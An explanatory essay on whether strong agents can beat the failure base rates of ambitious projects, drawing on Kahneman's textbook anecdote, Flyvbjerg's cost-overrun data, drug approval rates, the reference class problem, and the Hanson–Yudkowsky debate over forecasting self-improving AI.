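# Optimization power and base rates: can a strong agent beat the failure record of ambitious projects?

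## What is the disagreement about?

Most ambitious projects fail or fall well short of their plans, yet some people and organisations succeed even though similar projects have rarely done so. Psychologists, economists and writers on rationality disagree about what this record of failure implies for a new project run by capable people. A forecast based on the results of similar past projects is often far from one based on the plans and abilities of the people involved. The standard example is a school textbook that a team in Israel began in the 1970s.

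In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he convinced officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgement and decision making. His team included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, the dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After meeting every Friday afternoon for about a year, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to give the ministry a finished draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

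Then he asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, realised that about 40 percent of them had never finished. All the finishers he could think of had taken seven to ten years from the same stage. Still hoping his team was better than the others, Kahneman asked how its skills and resources compared. Fox said they were below average, though not by much. The team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

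Fox's 40 percent is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among past cases. The reference class is the set of past cases, here the curriculum teams he could remember. The team took the inside view when it forecast from the details of its own project, such as the chapters still to write and the time the first two had taken. Fox took the outside view when he set those details aside and recalled what had happened to similar teams. People now also use the two terms for other contrasts. The EA Forum wiki entry *Inside vs. outside view* lists one between trusting one's own reasoning alone and also weighing the fact that other people disagree. The two contrasts are easy to confuse because deferring to others and counting past cases both sound humble.

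Kahneman starts a forecast from the base rate. To guess the height of a woman in New York, one should begin with the average for women in the city, then go higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team. Fox's rating of the team's ability was the same kind of information, and it made a grim forecast slightly worse. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) had told the story earlier in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, and put the implied chance of failure at 50 percent. They do not explain the increase from 40 percent, which may reflect the low rating or just rounding.

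If Fox had said instead that this was the best team he had ever seen, we couldn't tell from the story whether the estimate should have dropped from eight years to seven or to two. The story also isn't much evidence for the outside view in general, because the numbers came from one man's memory and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke.

An optimizer is anything that steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. The term comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks the reader to imagine all the ways of arranging the atoms in a Toyota Corolla. Hardly any of them would make a working car, so anyone who builds one has brought about a very improbable outcome. An optimizer's optimization power is how improbable an outcome it can bring about, compared with what would happen without its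 steering, and can be expressed in bits.

How much optimization power a team has depends on the baseline. Compared with random typing, every team in Fox's memory had enormous power, including the ones that gave up, because chance would never produce even two coherent chapters. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, points out that people judge how impressive a solution is by comparing it with ordinary human competence rather than random noise. Base rates work similarly. Fox's 40 percent already includes the efforts of capable people who wanted to finish, so an agent who hopes to beat it needs more power than they had, or power over whatever stopped them. That power need not be intelligence. A commenter on the essay objected that wealth and influence also let people reach unlikely goals. This is awkward for a theory of intelligence but not for a forecaster, since money and a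 loyal minister also make a team more likely to finish.

### The case for the record

The people in a reference class had plans too, and many had reasons to think they would do better than their predecessors. Kahneman assumes this was true of the other curriculum teams, which knew the odds no better than his own team did. Divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems delayed his team. Each was too unlikely to plan for, and skill at writing textbooks doesn't protect against any of them. Similar things had presumably happened to the other teams, so their results were evidence of a risk that his team could not have found by studying its chapter outline.

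Kahneman and Lovallo hold that decision makers strongly tend to see their problem as unique, even when they could easily look up how similar ones turned out. They add that setting aside the special features of one's own case can seem irresponsible. I think this makes the error especially hard to correct, because the people making it feel they are being diligent.

There is some evidence that feeling like a special case is no help. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, asked the leaders of 219 completed IT projects how far they agreed, on a scale from one to ten, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun, so a project at the top of the scale overran by some 45 points more than one at the bottom. Delays showed no such pattern. The leaders answered after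 their projects had ended, and someone who has just overspent has a motive to call the project unique. Unusual projects may also be harder. And the question asked whether a project was different, not whether it was better. Still, the study gives no support to the idea that a sense of being exceptional marks out the projects that beat their forecasts.

If nearly everyone who starts a hard project believes that they are exceptional, the belief hardly helps to identify the few who are. Yudkowsky opposes this reasoning but reports it fairly. He calls it modest epistemology, the view that one should rarely expect to do much better than people in one's apparent reference class. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky 2017) presents one version based on the original study of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overrate themselves. Test-takers in the bottom half thought that they had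 done better than about 60 percent of the others, while those in the top half put the figure at about 70 percent. A high opinion of oneself is therefore only weak evidence of ability.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, pressed the point furthest in a mailing-list argument with Yudkowsky about when advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky had said that no past situation was similar enough to permit an outside view. Hanson proposed collecting all predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented, and counting how many came true. Those predictions would form a reference class for Yudkowsky's own. The class is crude, but Hanson (2005) argues in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

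### The case for the stronger agent

A base rate records what particular agents achieved with the skills and tools they had. Someone who wins most games at the local chess club should not expect to win as often against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. The player's win rate is accurate, but it comes from games against other people.

Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that past cases support a forecast when the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other and much the same forces are at work. For example, suppose a student keeps promising to finish homework nine or ten days early but keeps finishing only a day or two before the deadline. If the student next promises to finish eight days early, one can safely predict that it will be one day. Without that likeness the inference has little support, and on this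 view a much stronger agent is too different from the agents behind past projects for their record to support a forecast.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, his half of the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2005) had already argued that the outside view worked for the Israeli textbook because the reference class was obvious. When the class is not obvious, he says, people will find one that fits the answer they already have in mind, and he thought Hanson's collection of unprecedented predictions was an example. He later gave the name "reference class tennis" to the resulting dispute, in which each side cites a different class and neither can show that its own is the right one.

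The weight of a failure record also depends on how hard people were trying, and at what. *Inadequate Equilibria* uses an old economists' joke about a $20 bill on the pavement. If the bill has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station, it is probably fake, because thousands of people would have been glad to pick it up. On a quiet street, it may well be real. By the same reasoning, a long list of failures is strong evidence of difficulty if many able people had both the means and the incentive to succeed, and weaker evidence if few did.

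Another complaint is that appeals to the record can become impossible to answer. In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a character named Plato dismisses every difference between two cases as another special excuse. In *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), also a dialogue, a sceptic reminds a fictional version of Yudkowsky that "being wrong feels just like being right". The fictional Yudkowsky answers that one can say this to anybody, right or wrong, so it doesn't help to tell who is right. That is true, but if people who are wrong feel right just as often, the feeling doesn't help either, and a confident person needs some other evidence.

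The claim in that dialogue is also more limited than it may sound. The character explains that walking outside a reference class means no longer drawing conclusions about oneself from it, and that being outside it does not mean being better. He still needs some other basis for an estimate. A more recent version of the argument, the LessWrong post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025), has a similar limit. It maintains that base rates from people who worked without AI no longer fit people who have it, but it does not predict fewer outright failures. A startup can still find no customers, though according to the post a success can now amount to more.

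The two camps agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Planning Fallacy*, tells anyone whose project broadly resembles earlier ones to ask how long those took and to ignore whatever seems special about the new one. He warns that the answer will sound hideously long and will be true. Hanson, in a comment on the 2010 essay, agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and Kahneman adjusts for case-specific information. Probably none of them would have trusted the team's two-year estimate. They disagree about how different an agent must be from its predecessors before the forecast should change greatly, and about who has to show that difference and with what evidence.

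### Three separate questions

Arguments about base rates often treat three questions as one: how likely a project is to succeed, whether it is worth trying, and what the person doing it should think about. Answering one does not settle the others.

Fox's information was about the probability of success, but even that depends on what counts as success. His figures implied that about 60 percent of comparable teams finished, but schools may not adopt a finished book, and they did not adopt the one Kahneman's team produced.

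Whether to continue also depended on what the book was worth, what else the team could do with the years, and how much more work it could bear. "We should have quit that day," Kahneman writes, because none of them was willing to put in six more years with a 40 percent chance of failure. A team working on a vaccine might face the same odds and delay and think the project well worth continuing. It would accept Kahneman's forecast and disagree with him only about the stakes.

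The 1993 account observes that facing the facts can be intolerably demoralising. Kahneman's team quietly stopped discussing the forecast, and stopped long-term planning too. Someone who has weighed the odds and decided to continue gains little by going over them again while working, but Kahneman's team had never weighed them.

*Hero Licensing* separates the questions more clearly than many of the arguments about it. The fictional Yudkowsky gives a story he is writing a 10 percent chance of extraordinary success, while the sceptic would give it 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky also says, "My mental world is about the book, not about me." The 10 percent is a forecast, open to challenge like any other, and the remark describes where his attention goes while he writes. Even by his own estimate he will probably fall short of that success, so the sceptic cannot show that he should stop just by pointing this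 out.

The questions are connected in one way, because what people believe about their chances might change how hard they work. *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment on Christmas shopping by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues. People who first wrote out detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so the difference in forecasts did not affect when they finished. We cannot tell from a few weeks of shopping whether the same would hold for a team that learns, a year into its work, that it probably has at least seven more years to go.

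## How often do ambitious projects fail, and who is in the record?

Fox had to rely on memory alone. Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning scholar behind the study of IT leaders who thought their projects were unique, has spent decades collecting records of the estimated and actual costs of large projects. His colleague Alexander Budzier gives the latest totals in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). Half of the projects came in on or under budget. Only 8 percent were on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

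The same database therefore supports a success rate for large projects of either one in two or one in 200. The lower figure, 0.5 percent, needs the most care because it implies that surprisingly few of the projects that kept to budget and schedule, about one in sixteen, also delivered their benefits. *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, in the construction magazine ENR, describes earlier work by Flyvbjerg's group on 2,062 public projects. Benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate on average, while benefits fell 34 percent short of forecasts for rail and 58 percent short for bus rapid transit. The researchers cautioned that for most project types they had benefit data on only a few projects, so the 0.5 percent may depend heavily on which projects have such data.

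Cost records are much fuller. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared final with estimated cost for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They removed inflation and used the estimate that stood when the owner made the final decision to invest. About 51 percent of the projects exceeded it, but only about 18 percent did so by more than half. The differences between types are enormous, as a selection from their data makes clear:

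| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Share overrunning by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects cost 73 percent more than estimated on average, although more than four in five went over by no more than 50 percent. If those projects had matched their estimates on average, the rest would have had to overrun by an average of about 400 percent to produce the overall figure. A reserve of 73 percent is therefore more than a typical IT project needs, but far too small for a bad one.

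Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the extreme overruns with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects that exceed a given multiple of their estimated cost falls as a fixed power of that multiple. The power, called alpha, was 2.63 for solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines, which builders assemble from many copies of a standard part. Among these extreme overruns, about a sixth of the projects that reach twice their estimate also reach four times it. For all other types together, alpha was 0.97 and the share is about half. A Pareto distribution with an alpha of one or less has no finite average, because larger samples keep including overruns big enough to raise the sample average. Past averages are therefore a poor guide to how badly the next dam or software system could go, even though 0.97 is barely below one and no real project costs an infinite amount.

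### When does a project count as a failure?

*Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) lists the cost overruns of 22 Olympic Games held between 1968 and 2022. The failure rate is 100 percent if failure means going over budget, 77 percent (17 Games) if it means going over by more than half, and zero if it means that the Games did not take place.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) recounts that the Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million. Few people in Sydney would now call it a failure. Budzier contrasts it with a German supermarket chain's accounting system, which cost half a billion euros, went live on time and won industry awards. But fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped the system because it did not suit the business.

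Whether a project overruns also depends on its estimate. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes how NASA's engineers first estimated the cost of the Apollo programme at $10 billion, then raised that to $13 billion under criticism. The agency's leaders increased it to $20 billion before they went to Congress, and Apollo became a rare giant project that kept to its budget. Measured against the original estimate, the same spending would have counted as an overrun of around 100 percent.

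Planners often have reasons to err in the other direction. Flyvbjerg quotes an engineer on why cost estimates were always too low: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built." This makes it harder to use overruns as evidence about optimization power. A promoter who gets a railway built by understating its price has steered events very effectively, but the project still goes into the database as an overrun. The railway may also be worth having. In about 20 percent of the cases that ENR describes, unexpected benefits more than made up for the extra cost.

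### New firms and new drugs

Survival is the usual measure for new businesses. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34.7 percent of the private-sector establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating ten years later. Later cohorts look much the same so far. Rim (2025) reports in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* that 51.6 percent of the March 2019 cohort reached their fifth year, and the loan marketplace LendingTree puts first-year closures at 22.1 percent for the year to March 2025.

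The risk of closing falls as a business ages. Rim gives survival rates of about a third after ten years and a fifth after twenty, so a business that survives ten years has roughly a 60 percent chance of surviving another ten. About 5 percent of businesses close each year in that second decade, compared with 22 percent in the first year. The base rate for a project well under way can therefore be very different from the rate for one about to start.

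Survival is a rough measure of success. As the Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* explains, an establishment is usually a single location, so a healthy chain that shuts one branch adds a closure to the figures. Owners also close firms because they retire or find something better to do. But a firm can last ten years and pay its founder less than a job would have. Most new businesses aren't trying to become very large, so their survival rate overstates the chances of a founder who would consider anything less a failure.

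Drugs have a clearer measure of success, because a regulator either approves a drug or doesn't. Drugs entering human trials had a 6.7 percent chance of approval, according to data for 2014 to 2023 in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. That figure is the product of the success rates at four stages. About 47 percent of drugs passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and 28 percent of those passed Phase II, where researchers look for signs that the drug works. Of the drugs that reached the larger Phase III trials, 55 percent passed, and regulators approved 92 percent of those. The overall rate had been 7.9 percent three years earlier, but Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates held steady in 2025.

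Even here, changing what is counted doubles the success rate. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average of 14.3 percent for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. They counted each substance once and looked for its first approval. The 6.7 percent figure is based on 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease, as In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains. If a company tries a drug against five diseases and gets it approved for one, that counts as one success under the first method, but as one success and four failures under the second. Schuhmacher and colleagues also included only companies that existed throughout the period and kept producing new drugs, which leaves out any that ran out of money after a string of failures.

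AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies, at 8 percent, partly because it kept extending one drug, Humira, to new diseases, and only a drug's first approval counted. Humira's sales totaled almost $200 billion, far more than most approved drugs earn. In *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, only 49 percent of 190 drugs from 2004 to 2011 met a modest test of market success. If that share held for today's candidates, around 3 percent of those entering trials would be approved and meet that test.

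### The missing projects

Fox's 40 percent was the share of teams that never finished. The cost database has no such cases because Flyvbjerg and colleagues follow each project from the decision to invest until it goes live. The same rule would exclude the unfinished teams from Fox's sample, making it look as if every curriculum team succeeded in seven to ten years.

Projects that drag on also stay out of the data until they open. European Union auditors say that a set of cross-border transport links they first reviewed in 2020 is still far from opening, three decades after engineers designed most of the links, according to TravelMole's *Europe's multi-billion-dollar megaprojects bogged down by 17-year average delays*. Projects still under way can only be rated for risk. The consultancy Mace judges 11 percent of more than 5,000 very large projects to be at risk of significant delay or cancellation.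 In Britain, officials rated 10 of 68 major infrastructure and construction projects red, meaning that success appeared unachievable, according to BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* (2026). Some of those projects will recover, and nobody yet knows how many will be cancelled.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suspect that their sample looks too good because organisations that keep careful records and are willing to share them tend to be better run than most. Both gaps make the published record of ambitious projects look better than the true one.

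Abandoning a project isn't always a bad result, though. Norstella attributes part of the fall in Phase I success to biological markers that help companies recognise and stop hopeless programmes before paying for larger trials. Kahneman thought his own team should have quit too, which would have added another failure to Fox's list but saved everyone several years.

### Students and their deadlines

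Missing cases matter less when researchers enrol people before they finish the work and then follow all of them. Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average the students expected to need another 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third met their own date. The researchers also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. The average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by the date they gave. These averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true delays were longer.

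In another experiment, students named jobs they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Academic jobs took them 10.7 days instead of the 5.8 they had predicted, and other jobs took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been 70 to 74 percent sure of their predictions, but they finished only about 40 percent of the jobs on time.

The psychologists then had 78 students think aloud while making a forecast. About 71 percent of their thoughts concerned plans for the task, and 7 percent concerned past experience. In a further experiment, the bias, a tendency to overlook the record, disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the forecast.

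The inside view was still informative. Students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their estimates were too short on average, but multiplying each by about 1.6 would have removed the average error without changing the ranking. Taking an observer's position was not enough to make forecasts accurate, since students who forecast other people's completion times guessed too late.

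Flyvbjerg doubts how far such experiments apply to large projects, because most of them use students and simple tasks, without the political pressure to get a project funded. The theses, though, were real work that mattered to the students. Since the students had no budget to win, it is also hard to blame overruns entirely on deliberately low estimates.

### Who produced these results?

By the time a drug enters Phase I, chemists and biologists have chosen it as one of their better prospects. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a figure of about $6.1 billion in research spending per new drug at large companies. So the 6.7 percent, like Fox's 40 percent, already reflects the efforts of capable people, here with a lot of money at stake. This applies less to new businesses, since almost anyone can open one, and more to nuclear plants, which people build only after careful thought.

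People easily overlook how good their competitors are. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, demonstrated this with a game. In each round, players decided privately and simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Five entrants beyond capacity were enough to wipe out the group's profit. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on how well the players later did at puzzles or trivia in others.

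More people entered when skill decided the ranking, and the effect was much larger in groups whose members had volunteered knowing that skill at trivia would affect their pay. Players guessed fairly accurately how many others would enter. Most entrants expected the group of entrants to lose money but expected to make money themselves. They seem to have reasoned that they were good at trivia, which was probably true, and forgotten that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

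A chemist who reads that 6.7 percent of drugs succeed can make the same mistake. She may be much better at chemistry than most people, or even most chemists, but the relevant comparison is with the teams whose drugs make up the figure.

The experiment doesn't show that people always overrate themselves against rivals. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a 2007 study by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. Someone considering a famously difficult project may be too pessimistic about how they compare with others who might try it. A market game also has a fixed number of winners, unlike drug development, where a drug can work regardless of how good the other chemists are.

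### How much do the agents differ?

An average success rate can combine very different agents. Suppose a tenth of the teams in a field succeed 60 percent of the time and the rest succeed 1 percent of the time. The base rate is then about 7 percent, though no team has a 7 percent chance of success. If the drug industry were like this, a team in the better group would be right to ignore the published rate.

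Budzier says that most projects spend 3 to 5 percent of their cost on planning, while those that meet their budget, schedule and promised benefits spend 20 to 30 percent. The comparison rests on only about 110 successes, or 0.5 percent of his 22,000 projects, and some kinds of project may be both easier to plan and easier to deliver.

The drug companies provide a better test, since they all face the same regulator. Schuhmacher and colleagues report approval rates from 8 percent at AbbVie to 23 percent at Amgen. The Amgen figure doesn't match their count of 13 approvals from 95 substances, which is 14 percent. By the counts, Novo Nordisk leads with 6 from 29, or 21 percent. Either way, the companies appear to differ widely in ability.

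Taken together, the 18 companies' success rates vary no more than they would by chance, so luck could account for all of the differences. If each company had the same underlying success rate of 13 percent, one with 60 substances in trials would get about eight approvals on average, but anything from three to thirteen (5 to 22 percent) would be unremarkable. The companies may still differ in ability. They had an average of 116 substances each, which is too few to reveal a modest advantage, and an able company might choose harder diseases and end up with an ordinary rate.

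Olympic cost overruns range from 2 percent to 720 percent, another wide spread within one reference class. Beijing had one of the two lowest, at 2 percent for the 2008 Summer Games, but went 149 percent over for the 2022 Winter Games. Summer and Winter Games are different undertakings, but anyone who had taken the 2008 result as proof of a superior organiser would have badly underestimated the 2022 overrun.

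To show that ability explains such differences, we would need several attempts by each agent at tasks of similar difficulty, and a measure of ability or effort taken before the results. If higher-rated agents succeeded more often than lower-rated ones, by more than chance would explain, and those ahead in one period stayed ahead in the next, the average success rate would be a poor forecast for the best agents. Some evidence of this kind comes from founders who start several companies and from firms that changed their methods and tracked the results.

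## Which past projects are similar enough to count?

Suppose a government orders software to monitor a nuclear waste store. In Flyvbjerg's cost database, 18 percent of IT projects and about half of nuclear waste stores went more than 50 percent over budget. The software project belongs to both classes, so its risk of an overrun that large appears to be either about one in five or about one in two, depending on which class is used.

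Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines it for a case *e* and an outcome *F* that either happens or doesn't. Past data can give us Pr(*F* | *S*), the frequency of the outcome in a large enough class *S*, but not Pr(*F* | *e*), the probability for that one case. The problem arises when *e* belongs to two classes, *S*₁ and *S*₂, neither of which contains the other, and Pr(*F* | *S*₁) differs from Pr(*F* | *S*₂).

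Their example is a puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. Of all the people there, 99 percent got in without paying, but the rate was only 10 percent among former Boy Scouts and about 33 percent among Canadians. Alfred, who was at the rodeo, is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he failed to pay is therefore 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on which group you use, and nobody has figures for Canadian former Scouts because Alfred is the only one.

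The chance that Alfred sneaked in could easily lie outside the range between the Scouts' 10 percent and the Canadians' 33 percent. Among everyone at the rodeo, the odds of having paid are 1 to 99. Among Scouts they are 9 to 1, which is 891 times higher, and among Canadians they are 2 to 1, which is 198 times higher. If being a Scout and being Canadian are independent pieces of evidence, both multipliers apply. The odds that Alfred paid are then 1,782 to 1, and the chance that he sneaked in is below 0.1 percent. But perhaps the Scouts paid because a local troop bought its tickets together, and Alfred wasn't with the troop. In that case his years as a Scout are very weak evidence that he paid. We can't tell from the three rates alone which explanation is right.

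*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that accounts of probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency face versions of the problem, as frequency accounts do, if they are to guide our expectations. Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. Alfred's chance of having sneaked in is 10 percent given that he was a Scout and 33 percent given that he is Canadian, and those statements don't conflict. But Hájek concedes that part of the problem remains, because someone deciding whether to charge Alfred for a ticket still has to act on one number.

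### Narrowing the class

Roth and Tolbert report that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the most specific class that has reliable data. For the monitoring software, that would mean looking for earlier software projects at nuclear sites. A commenter on *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a 2009 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, similarly recommends using the overlap of the competing classes. If there are no data on the overlap, Reichenbach held that one should collect some before drawing any conclusion.

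A narrower class of past projects resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, so its success rate is less certain. If 10 out of 100 past projects succeeded, the underlying rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. If 1 out of 10 succeeded, it could be anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Exceptional people have the best reason to ask whether the general rate applies to them, but they also have the fewest comparable cases. Many people have founded a company, but few have founded three successful ones, fewer still did so in one industry, and perhaps none of those then tried to build a nuclear reactor. Each added criterion makes the comparison fairer, but eventually the class contains only the agent.

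Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, described the ideal reference class as homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further wouldn't change the frequency of the outcome. Saying that a team is too strong for the base rate implies that its class isn't homogeneous, and that someone could have sorted the earlier teams in advance into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The sorting has to use something people recorded beforehand, such as how many projects each team had finished, because once the outcomes are known, it's easy to credit the winners with qualities like vision. A sceptic, in turn, can't prove that an agent is ordinary from its ordinary-looking record, because no finite amount of data can confirm that a class has no further useful divisions.

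### Many forecasts and single forecasts

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many similar predictions. Suppose two statistical models estimate the chance of approval for thousands of drugs. Both match the past averages for every class anyone has thought to check, but they often disagree about particular drugs. To reconcile them, one first collects the drugs on which their estimates differ by more than, say, five percentage points. One then splits these drugs into two groups, according to which model gives the higher estimate, and takes the larger group.

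In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than five points, so at least one model must miss the group's true approval rate by more than 2.5 points. The group is a new reference class, and data on what happened to such drugs show which model to correct. Each correction reduces that model's average squared error. One then repeats the procedure on the remaining disagreements. Because the error cannot fall below zero, the corrections have to stop, and by then the two models agree on nearly everything.

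Roth and Tolbert estimate that two fairly good models would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 past cases to agree within five points on 95 percent of predictions. That is more cases than the 22,000 projects in the Project Management Institute's totals. By the same formula, which ignores constant factors, the models would need only about 3,000 cases to agree within ten points on 90 percent of predictions. Disputes about drugs or IT projects in general therefore look solvable with existing data.

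But the method cannot settle an argument about one project. If one forecaster had given Kahneman's textbook a 60 percent chance of being finished and another 10 percent, its completion would have favoured the first forecast without showing that either was wrong. Even with unlimited data, the method may not settle the argument about exceptional agents, because the guarantee allows the models' predictions to keep differing on a small share of cases, and those agents could all be in that share. The method also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which someone who claims to be a new kind of agent denies.

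### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about the arrival of AI able to improve itself, an event that would happen only once. In 2005 Yudkowsky claimed that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. Hanson answered that people make useful comparisons under much weaker conditions. He suggested starting with his class of supposedly unprecedented predictions, recording other characteristics of each prediction, and using regression to account for them all.

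Yudkowsky asked why anyone should choose that class rather than predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N (as Robin Hanson's does). Nobody had published a list of unprecedented predictions. Whoever compiled one would have to decide what belonged on it, and would probably remember the examples that suited their argument. He wrote that in a real outside view, one can look up a paper or ask an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. Fox's recollection of other curriculum teams would just about qualify. But Yudkowsky declined to list what makes a class obvious, because he thought each item would give people something new to argue about in their own favour. He may be right, but without such a list, two honest people who each find a different class obvious have no way to settle their disagreement.

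By 2008 Hanson had a more substantial proposal, in which history consists of a few long periods of steady growth separated by abrupt accelerations. The figures below are his, as Yudkowsky quotes them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, except for the last column, which is derived from the others.

| What was growing | Starting date | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
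| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming population | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 15 years (58 at first) | about 57 times |

If another acceleration came and resembled the earlier ones, it would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three and 14 weeks. Hanson projected one to two weeks. He also expected the gains to be spread fairly widely, as he thought they increasingly had been in past transitions, and saw no sign in the record that one AI built in a basement would take over the world. Yudkowsky thought a single self-improving AI might well pull far ahead of everyone else. Their argument about growth rates therefore rested on a disagreement about how far one optimizer can outdo its predecessors. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics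 Of The Singularity*, Hanson conceded that a social and economic theory like his isn't as accurate or testable as one in physics.

A LessWrong user called taw preferred a different reference class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put its success rate at 0 percent. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick major changes in how optimization happens. He counted two, the origin of life and the time when human design began to do what only evolution had done before. He concluded that people who expect things to continue much as before end up looking far too cautious.

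The three classes gave three incompatible forecasts. Yudkowsky pointed out that each class would look like the obvious choice if its forecast came true. If one AI raced ahead alone, people would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole world economy sped up, they would compare that to the invention of farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare the predictions about AI to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be vague.

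The figure of 0 percent depends on what counts as a new world, just as the base rate for the Olympic Games depends on which outcome people count. Other users objected that the Industrial Revolution had brought a new world. When Yudkowsky mentioned powered flight, nuclear weapons and the internet, a different user replied that none of them had changed the long-run rate of economic growth. That may be true, but the Wright brothers still achieved powered flight after everyone before them had failed.

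Yudkowsky's test is that a new case should be at least as similar to the old cases as they are to each other. This rules out less than he suggests, because animal brains, hunting, farming and factories have so little in common that self-improving AI might pass easily. Hanson's series is weak because it contains only three transitions, their speed-ups differ by a factor of almost five, and there is little reason to think the same forces produced them all. Nearly anything can fit into a class of very different cases, but such a class won't support a precise forecast. Yudkowsky's further requirement that similar forces be at work in each case therefore matters more than the similarity test.

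Hanson replied in the comments that he thought it unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion, since he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He said the two sides used different kinds of abstractions. Outside views rely on surface features that have proved useful many times, while inside views rely on concepts about a thing's inner workings and on longer chains of inference. He thought both should be judged by how well grounded their abstractions are. He asked Yudkowsky to say what the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why it was safe to leave it out, and how earlier people had fared when they reasoned with the same concepts.

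Yudkowsky did not object to the request in that form, but he worried that Hanson might consider the argument won once he had shown that his abstractions were closer to the surface. Yudkowsky suggested listing the events on each side without labels such as "growth mode", then asking how much one could infer from them about the future. He thought the invention of farming would then seem to have very little bearing on AI.

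Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which class to use for a first meeting with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious class was past meetings between peoples on Earth. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extend the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, and expect extremely peaceful aliens. Hanson hadn't claimed that there is always a single correct class, and he accepted that other statistics were relevant too, such as the number of stars that aliens have visibly consumed (none so far).

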